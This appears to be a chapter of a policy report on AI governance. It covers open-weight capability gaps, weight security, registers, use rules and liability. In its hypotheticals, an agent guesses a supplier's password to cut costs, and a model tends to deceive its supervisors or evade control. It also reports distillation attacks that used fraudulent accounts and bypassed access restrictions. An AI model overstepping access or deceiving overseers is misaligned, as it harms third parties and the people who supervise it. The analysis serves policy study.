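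Dangerous skills may spread more slowly than general ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) compared models on computer security and found that the leading open model, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months for open models released earlier in 2026, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

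Other measurements don't show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions but only four to six months behind on public ones. The most likely reason is that developers can train for questions they have seen, which would make public scores overstate open models' ability.

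All of these figures count from the public release of a closed model. As Raschka pointed out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who got into a laboratory might gain more than the public gap suggests. Still, the estimates range from two to ten months, and weight security rules do not affect any of them. The California legislature recognized part of the problem in its findings, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. They acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

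AISI cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. By September there was some evidence that they could. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a skill Anthropic had first offered only to selected defenders had appeared about five months later in another company's model, with weak safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with that company, but an independent test of the company's previous model also found little protection. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the dangerous tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

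### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection. The complaints of 2026 are about companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Alibaba faced similar accusations over the summer. By September, Anthropic was naming seven Chinese laboratories, according to a report on the website of radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

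If each of these exchanges held 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Training on that much text takes a tiny fraction of the usual compute, so distillation gets around compute thresholds. It also gets around weight security, even at level 5, because it uses the model's answers rather than its weights.

How much the accused companies gained is less certain. The accusers would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors, and outsiders can't see what went into the Chinese models. Companies that distil also need good engineers and a capable model to start from. DeepSeek's published methods for training cheaply were useful to others whether or not it had copied answers.

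Developers are trying to stop distillation themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one of the changes, which stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Others doubt that such defences will hold for long, including Uren (2026) in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

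If Anthropic's figures are right, its control over its own service has done more against distillation than any law so far. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the US government had neither blacklisted the accused developers nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

### Cambridge Analytica and the limits of security law

People can also do harm with a model without copying its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. The people running them used Claude through the normal service. Anthropic could find and stop them because the model ran on computers it could monitor, which is a strong argument for keeping weights closed. These cases don't show how many other operations went undetected.

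Data security law has the same problem. It usually penalises an organisation when an outsider breaks in, but does less when someone with permission causes the damage. Solove and Hartzog criticised this preoccupation with breaches in their book *Breached!* (2022).

Cambridge Analytica is the best-known example. Its data came from a personality quiz app by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Facebook allowed the quiz to collect the data, but Kogan broke Facebook's terms by passing it to the consultancy. Facebook found out in December 2015, told those involved to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. When newspapers reported the story in March 2018, a Facebook lawyer called the claim of a data breach "completely false", because nobody had broken into a system or stolen a password.

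American breach notification laws were of little use when Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, since the data didn't include the card or licence numbers that usually trigger them. The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was largely for breaking a promise Facebook made in a 2012 settlement, not to mislead users about their control over their data. SB 53 likewise holds developers to their promises. The British regulator went further and treated Facebook's failure to check apps as a security failure in itself, so a broadly worded security duty can cover access that the company allowed. It fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum at the time.

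Distillation resembles the Cambridge Analytica case more than it resembles burglary. The data leaves through an interface that the company built for customers, and the recipient breaks the terms of service. The company can then close accounts but can't make anyone delete what they have. The comparison is weaker on harm, because the damage to any election remains unproven. The British regulator later found that Cambridge Analytica's methods were mostly ordinary and that some of the firm's own staff doubted them.

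### Why theft may justify its own rule

The best argument for weight security rules is that theft by a state may be the one route to harm that no later rule can remedy. A court can't make a foreign intelligence agency pay damages, and rules on how models are used don't bind it. Shavell's reasons for acting before harm occurs are therefore especially strong here.

A law may still be needed even though developers already have a commercial reason to guard their weights, because they consider only their own losses. If an agency used a stolen model for weapons research or espionage and never sold access to it, the developer might lose hardly any customers while others suffered great damage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published an essay that draws on the RAND work and calls for a national effort to reach level 5.

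Weights also suit an artifact rule better than personal data does. They form one identifiable file that the developer knows it has, and locking up that file directly reduces the danger of theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the methods and know-how behind a model, which are harder to lock up because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can sometimes pass them on in a brief conversation. A spy who learned a better training method could use it in every later model, whereas stolen weights slowly go out of date.

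Spending heavily to keep a model's weights from a foreign agency seems poor value if the agency can download a similar open model within months. Supporters of weight security can answer that developers of open models may stop publishing their best work, and that a few months can matter. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders, with access to the best closed models, to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

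The Code of Practice fits this reasoning because it exempts models that an open model has overtaken, so its requirements apply only to models whose theft would give the thief something new. The exemption could be hard to apply, though, because open models lag closed ones by two to ten months depending on the test, and a model may lead in one dangerous skill while trailing in everything else.

### The worry about open release

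Critics fear that governments will move from requiring companies to guard model weights to forbidding them to publish any. The two rules rest on similar reasoning. If stolen weights are dangerous because whoever holds them can remove the safeguards, published weights are dangerous for the same reason.

President Biden's executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, to study models with widely available weights. The agency's July 2024 report recommended against restricting them for the time being. It advised the government to collect evidence, build the expertise to judge it, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

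The agency's test was marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web searches. The first open model with a new dangerous skill may add a lot of risk, but an eleventh with the same skill adds almost none. The test answers part of the critics' worry because it doesn't treat every open release as a threat, but a government that follows it must be able to identify the releases that would add a lot of risk before they are published.

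A restriction would also have drawbacks. Hospitals or companies can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to anyone, and AISI uses such models for safety research that requires access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software and has an interest in the outcome.

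American policy on open weights has mostly been permissive so far. The January 2025 export rule exempted them, and that July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release them. A year later, rivalry with China created pressure for restrictions. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described renewed interest in banning Chinese models after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and noted that a ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. Mozilla's report says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

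In November 2026 officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It would apply based on a model's country of origin, which is weak evidence of whether that model is dangerous.

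China's draft comes closer to what the critics fear. It exempts technology that is already public but offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company could need permission before releasing new weights. Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open models, so even a light licensing step could affect what developers everywhere can download.

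## Registers of data processing and of AI models

Officials need to know that a company's models exist before they can decide what the company may do with them. For a similar reason, the EU's 1995 Directive made most organisations notify a national regulator before they processed personal data by computer. The GDPR dropped this duty in 2018. China, the EU and New York have since created registers for AI.

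### What organisations filed, and who looked

Article 18 of the Directive required organisations to notify regulators of their data processing. Under Article 19, the notice had to give the organisation's name and address, its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, any planned transfers outside the EU, and a general description of its security. Article 20 required regulators to examine especially risky kinds of processing in advance, and Article 21 required a register that anyone could inspect. Countries could exempt harmless kinds of processing from notification. They could also exempt organisations that appointed an independent official to keep the register in-house, as many in Germany did.

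Readers seldom learned much from the entries. British firms could start from a template for their line of business, and typical purposes were as general as "staff administration" and "accounts and records". The register was more useful to the British regulator as a source of income, since most organisations paid £35 a year and the fees funded its data protection work.

The duty to register did help in one notorious case. In 2009 the regulator's investigators raided a business in the English Midlands that kept secret files on 3,213 construction workers, many of them union activists, and checked names against the files for building companies. Its owner, Ian Kerr, had never registered, and a court fined him £5,000 for that offence, which was easy to prove. But the register couldn't lead investigators to a business that wasn't on it, and they had found Kerr by following up a newspaper article.

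GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement* explains that lawmakers abolished the duty because it created administrative and financial burdens without always improving protection, but it gives no figures. When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it put the cost to businesses at €130 million a year. The benefits are much harder to count, because nobody sees the harm a regulator prevents by spotting a bad plan on a form. The decision to abolish the duty was therefore based more on experience than on measurement.

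Under the GDPR, organisations keep their own records of data processing and show them to the regulator on request. Those with fewer than 250 employees are partly exempt. Organisations also write their own impact assessments for risky projects, and have to consult the regulator only if they can't reduce the risk. Most of the paperwork remains, but organisations no longer routinely send it to the regulator. Regulators waste less time on harmless cases, but they depend on each organisation to recognise its own risky ones.

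### China's filings

China has two kinds of filing. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, dates the first to March 2022. Companies must file recommendation algorithms that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as those that choose what appears in a news or video feed, and carry out a security assessment. Since January 2023, the duty has also covered services that generate voices, images or text, and the companies that supply their technology. A company has ten working days after launch to file, and the public sees a short description and a filing number.

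The second kind, for generative AI services such as chatbots, dates from August 2023 and is more demanding. The provider applies through its provincial regulator before opening the service to the public. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the provider should test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. The Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, then publishes the names of the services whose applications succeed.

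By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed this national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications that call an already filed model had completed a lighter registration with local regulators. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives 48 more filings for January and February, and a second Digital Policy Alert notice gives 72 for March and April. The two notices bring the totals to 868 filed services and 530 registered applications by the end of April 2026.

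The Chinese word for this procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but companies treat it as permission. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when regulators cleared the first group of models. Local officials have also penalised websites for offering chatbots that nobody had filed. The regulators' strictness is harder to judge because they publish successful filings but not refusals.

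The trigger suits the government's aim of controlling what chatbots tell the public, but it would suit other aims badly. A company has to file a modest chatbot with a large audience but not a model it uses only internally, however capable that model is.

Local governments also use the register to promote their AI industries. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total, as an industrial achievement. Officials who compete to have the most filed models have some reason to help companies file, which may conflict with examining them closely.

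### Two registers in the EU

The AI Act has two registration duties. The first depends on intended use. High-risk systems, mostly those intended for sensitive purposes such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, must be registered in a database, but the same software sold for sorting holiday photos does not have to be. The second depends on size and requires notifying the Commission of very large models.

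Under the amended act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must register high-risk systems in the database before selling them. Each entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is on sale, and a declaration that it complies with the act. Public authorities that use such a system must also register and summarize their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Anyone can search the database except for a closed section, which holds systems used in policing, migration and border control.

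Providers can also decide that a system on a sensitive list isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task such as putting job applications in date order. They must still register it. The Commission tried to remove this duty in 2025 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light*, 2026), but both the Parliament and the Council put it back, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

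Keeping the duty to register was sensible, because regulators seldom hear about the cases a trigger misses. Officials can look for those cases in a list of systems whose makers placed them just outside the high-risk category.

 

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls this registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but no longer requires providers to list the countries where the system is on sale or summarize why they consider it exempt. An entry will still name the legal condition the provider relied on. National authorities can ask for the full reasoning, but a journalist or a rejected job applicant will no longer find a summary of it in the register.

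The same regulation postponed the rules that define high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. It did not expressly postpone the registration duty, but providers probably have nothing to register until those rules apply.

An AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Any arguments against the presumption go in the same notice. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. It must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

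### New York's list of companies

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

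The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The statute doesn't require any information about the models, although the office can add questions to the form. A developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details or a model's ownership change. The office publishes the list of companies that have filed and charges them for its running costs, much as registration fees funded the British regulator.

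A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which a company counts as "large", though other penalties may also apply.

The public and the office get information about the models in other ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers publish a report on each new frontier model on their websites. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. From 2028, the office must publish an anonymized report on incidents each year and recommend changes to the law.

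### The case for a national registry

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly argued for registration on the grounds that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about the leading models. Officials therefore couldn't tell whether a model might break export controls or help someone make a weapon, or even who was building the next one. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, and the three didn't regard the companies as careless. But they thought executives who answer to shareholders shouldn't be the only people with this knowledge.

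Under one proposed registry, developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4 would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities. The weights would stay with the developer. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Registration would carry no other duties at first. Officials would learn about the technology by running the registry, and lawmakers could decide later whether some models needed a licence.

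Hadfield and colleagues conceded that nearly everyone who registered would mean no harm. They thought the registry would expose the rest, because a developer who avoided such a light duty would deserve a closer look. The Kerr case only partly supports this, since his failure to register gave prosecutors an offence, but someone had to discover him first. Large training runs are easier to discover than a private card index because they need thousands of chips whose owners keep records. Small models are no easier to discover than a card index, and neither are downloaded models, whose users don't buy services from anyone.

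The small number of entries is a stronger reason to expect better results than in 1995. British officials had several hundred thousand organisations on their register and couldn't have studied each one. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above the European compute threshold by June 2025, few enough for a small team of specialists to read each file closely. This advantage shrinks as the technology spreads, because a threshold fixed at GPT-4's abilities would cover more and more ordinary models.

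*AI Model Registries* (2024), a fuller proposal that Hadfield wrote with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, would have developers report a model before public deployment. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the dangers that worry lawmakers, such as theft of the weights, begin as soon as the model exists. The European notice, which is timed from training, would reach officials earlier.

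### A list or a licence

Registers differ most in whether an official can refuse a registration. Some are lists, where a company only has to file a complete and truthful form, while others are licences, where it has to wait for a decision on the merits. Either kind can come with a ban on operating without registration. New York's law and the 2023 proposal both contain such a ban, but neither lets officials turn a company away because its model is dangerous.

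| Register | What gets an entry | Who can see it | Can officials refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 Directive | An organisation's data processing | Anyone | Seldom, after an advance check of risky processing |
| China, generative AI | A public service | Names public, tests seen by regulators | In practice, yes |
| EU database | A high-risk system, or one its maker considers exempt | Anyone, apart from the closed section | No, though some biometric systems need an outside certificate |
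| EU notification | A very large model | The Commission, with a public list | No, but it can reject a claim that the model is harmless |
| New York | A large developer | The office, with a public list | No |
| 2023 proposal | A large model | Government | No, but it can strike off a developer for deceit |

A register prevents harm only if somebody uses its entries, for example to choose whom to inspect or to find the right person after an accident. New York's contact details would help after an accident. Licensing ensures that an official reviews each case, but it requires many more skilled staff. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 required a permit for almost every computer file on people. In 1982 parliament limited individual permits to the more sensitive files. China's regulators, who cleared more than one generative AI service a day in 2025, face a similar strain.

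This supports the order that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, in which officials run a register before they grant licences. The risk is that lawmakers stop at the register and consider the problem solved.

### One model, many versions

All these registers depend on officials being able to say what one entry stands for. Suppose a developer has three models, updates each one monthly, and sells them to companies that together build 200 products on each model. A register of developers would have one entry and a register of models three, or 36 a year if every update counts as a new model. A register of products would have 600 entries, or 7,200 a year if companies must register each product again after every update.

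Lawmakers have tried to manage this by exempting small changes. In the EU, a high-risk system needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. New York requires a new report for a substantially modified model, but leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. A developer that sets a high threshold can keep an old report online while the model gains new abilities through many modest updates.

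A fault in one model may affect hundreds of products. China requires a national filing for the model and local registration for the applications that call it, which must display the model's name and filing number. The EU's registration form for high-risk systems has no field for the underlying model. If the Commission found a dangerous flaw in a model on its own list, it couldn't use the database to find which recruitment or credit systems relied on it. It would have to ask the developer or the companies that sell those systems.

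## Liability and use rules for AI

Officials who find a recruitment tool in the EU's database still need rules on what its maker and users may do. The AI Act sets these rules according to a system's purpose. It bans a few purposes and attaches duties to a longer list of others, whereas liability law doesn't need such a list.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain uses of AI. Employers and schools may not use software that reads people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies may not build face databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and police may not predict crimes from a person's profile alone. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

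Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. They cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to the amending regulation, a user breaks the bans only by setting out to make such material. A provider breaks them by selling a system intended for that purpose. A provider also breaks them by selling an ordinary image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, if it hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

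This ban on a use therefore also puts a duty on the toolmaker. Lawmakers had good reason to do this, because the companies that offer the generators are much easier to reach than the people who make the pictures, who are numerous and hard to find.

The EU AI Act allows high-risk uses of AI but requires providers to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas including biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. In a set of worked examples, the European Commission classified as high-risk a system that evaluates jobseekers, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. Annex I separately covers AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

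Whether the act's high-risk duties apply depends mostly on the purpose that the provider states. A chatbot's maker can exclude hiring in its terms of service, but an employer can still paste 500 CVs into the chatbot and ask for the best ten. The act therefore treats anyone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use as its provider, with all of a provider's duties. This covers the employer formally, but a small employer is unlikely to know about the duties and could hardly carry them out without access to the model.

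### Why the high-risk rules are late

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The July 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's main reasons were that the technical standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Lawmakers thought keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than it was worth.

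A law can require "appropriate" accuracy, but engineers need standards that tell them what to measure. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026 and covers how providers manage quality, according to the European Parliament.

Meanwhile, the duties for very large models began on time in August 2025. The difference in timing came from the need for standards, not from the choice of a threshold over a list of uses. The list has been settled since 2024, but deciding what a good recruitment tool or exam grader looks like takes a long time whatever triggers the rules. For large models, the Commission has not requested standards and relies on the voluntary Code of Practice instead.

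The delay also reduces protection beyond the sixteen months themselves. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years.

Critics on the other side think lawmakers changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provided more time. If she is right, the same dispute will return in 2027.

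### Whether a model can be safe in itself

Use rules have a theoretical defence as well as a practical one. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who had worked on the Netflix re-identification, and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI safety is not a model property* in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

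Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to get them to open a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to look at a document. The linked page does the damage, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To keep a model from helping with phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, including honest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious sites.

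They made the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could summarise true news stories for someone who then added a misleading frame. They cited research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave child sexual abuse material as an example of output that is unacceptable in any setting. They also listed sexual images made without consent at first, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. The new European ban fits this correction quite well, because it requires a provider whose system is intended to make nude images to have a way to collect and prove consent outside the model.

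Other researchers accept much of this but reject the general claim. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so each case needs its own judgement. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare two traditions. Engineers judge a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather, while people who work on frontier models look for traits that might matter anywhere, such as an ability to evade human control.

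That last trait is the weak point of the 2024 essay, which was mainly about misuse and conceded that its argument applies less strongly to other failures. If a model tends to deceive the people who supervise it, it carries that tendency into every product. The essay's claim that information about biological weapons was easy to find online and the laboratory work was the hard part has also aged. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

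By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had set out a broader position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They favour many kinds of defence, of which making models behave well is only one, and want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put limited faith in keeping them from people who would misuse them. This position leaves room for thresholds. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

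### The investors' version

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a simpler version of the argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, which compares a model to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the hammer maker. In its advice on the US government's AI plan, a16z made the same point about computers, saying that no law tells anyone how to build them.

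The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have put money behind this view. They each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The fund wants one federal law to override state laws on AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the industry's funds also aimed to punish legislators who push for state rules.

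Andreessen Horowitz has invested in AI companies, including large ones such as OpenAI and xAI, and its stakes would be worth more if the law put fewer duties on AI development. In an interview with Lawfare, its head of AI policy stressed that compliance costs burden small companies more, and that some of them have nobody working on policy. This is true of many regulations, but it is a weaker objection to compute thresholds, which exempt nearly all start-ups, and to California's heavier duties, which begin at $500 million in revenue.

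The hammer is a poor comparison in one important way, because its maker can't see who is using it, while a company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request and can close an account. For that reason, Narayanan and Kapoor, who share the firm's doubts about regulating models, would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Hammer makers also face liability, since a person injured when the head flies off in normal use can sue them.

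### Harms that a use rule misses

Harm can happen before anyone uses a product. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. A use rule doesn't apply if a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model, or if a model causes an accident while its developer is still testing it.

The second gap is criminals, such as people who run voice-cloning frauds. They are already breaking the law, and one more offence adds little if the police can't find them. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images as well documented, though data on how common it is remain limited. The European ban on sexual images avoids this problem only because it also binds providers.

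AI agents create a newer gap. Suppose a firm tells an agent to cut its software bills, and the agent guesses a supplier's password and reads its confidential price list. The firm used the agent for ordinary bookkeeping, which is not on any list of high-risk uses. Most crimes of this kind require intent, and nobody at the firm meant to break in. The supplier might still have a claim for damages, so liability fits this case better than a use rule does.

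### Everyday harm from small models

Use rules do much better on harms that don't depend on a model's size. A model for ranking job applications might have 10 million weights and learn from a billion tokens of old files. By the six-times formula, training it would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold.

Suppose employers use this model on a million applicants a year, 300,000 of them over 50. If the model's bias cuts the older applicants' chance of an interview from 20 percent to 16 percent, 12,000 of them lose an interview each year. A compute threshold would not identify such a model, and most of the applicants would not notice the bias either. Of every 100 older applicants, 80 would have been turned down anyway and 4 more are turned down because of the model, and none of the 84 can tell which group they are in.

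People who can't see that they have been harmed seldom sue, which is one of Shavell's reasons for regulating before harm occurs. A duty to test a system before selling it applies whether or not anyone notices the harm. One unusually persistent job applicant, Derek Mobley, did sue the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications through its platform. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

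### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

A harm rule can bind a developer, a seller or a user even if nobody listed the danger beforehand. But a claimant, such as a patient told by a pharmacy's chatbot to take ten times the correct dose, has to fit the case into one of a few legal forms.

Under negligence, the patient must show that the pharmacy or the developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that other companies run. Under strict liability, the patient only has to show that the chatbot caused the injury, however careful everyone was. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability falls in between. The patient must show that the product was defective, which in the United States often means pointing to a safer design or a missing warning, but doesn't have to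 prove carelessness as such.

Liability and use rules are both harder to apply to AI. Two patients can ask a model the same question and get different answers, and the developer holds the evidence of how it built and tested the model. Courts also disagree on whether software is a product or a service, and product liability applies only to products.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

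The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the 12,000 applicants would get nothing under it. It also exempts noncommercial free and open-source software, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people claim under national negligence rules, which can cover some of these losses. In some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants outside the scope of the product directive still depend on national law.

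In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products under federal law. Individuals, states and the federal government could sue a developer for a defective design or a missing warning. A company that deployed an AI system could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to escape liability.

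### The first chatbot cases

American courts have begun to consider liability for AI harms without a new statute. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life following months of conversations with one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

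In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so the ruling is not binding in other cases.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over alleged harm to minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

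These suits have several advantages that most others would lack. The injury is beyond dispute, so they avoid the problem of proving harm that defeated most plaintiffs in *TransUnion*. The conversations survive as evidence, and the defendants can pay. The cause is still in dispute, but the cases show that liability can reach a kind of harm that no compute threshold was designed to address.

### A firm that cannot pay for the disaster

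Liability works poorly for rare disasters when the injurer can't pay for the harm, a problem Shavell described. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The developer can lose at most the $20 billion it is worth.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.5% | |
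| Expected harm to everyone | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected liability of the firm | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs $300 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm. But it saves the firm only $100 million, so executives who care only about money won't buy it. Real executives may also fear for their reputations or their families, but the law adds very little to those motives.

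Switching from negligence to strict liability doesn't help. After a disaster, an American court applying negligence would probably find the firm careless, because the precaution cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Under strict liability the firm would lose even more easily. Under either rule, the victims would collect at most $20 billion.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm were worth at least $60 billion, since half a percent of $60 billion is $300 million. Some developers are worth far more than that, so for a disaster of this size the problem mostly concerns smaller companies. If the harm is greater and rarer, the problem also affects the largest ones. With a 0.01 percent chance of $10 trillion in harm, a firm would need to be worth $6 trillion.

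### Weil's damages for near misses

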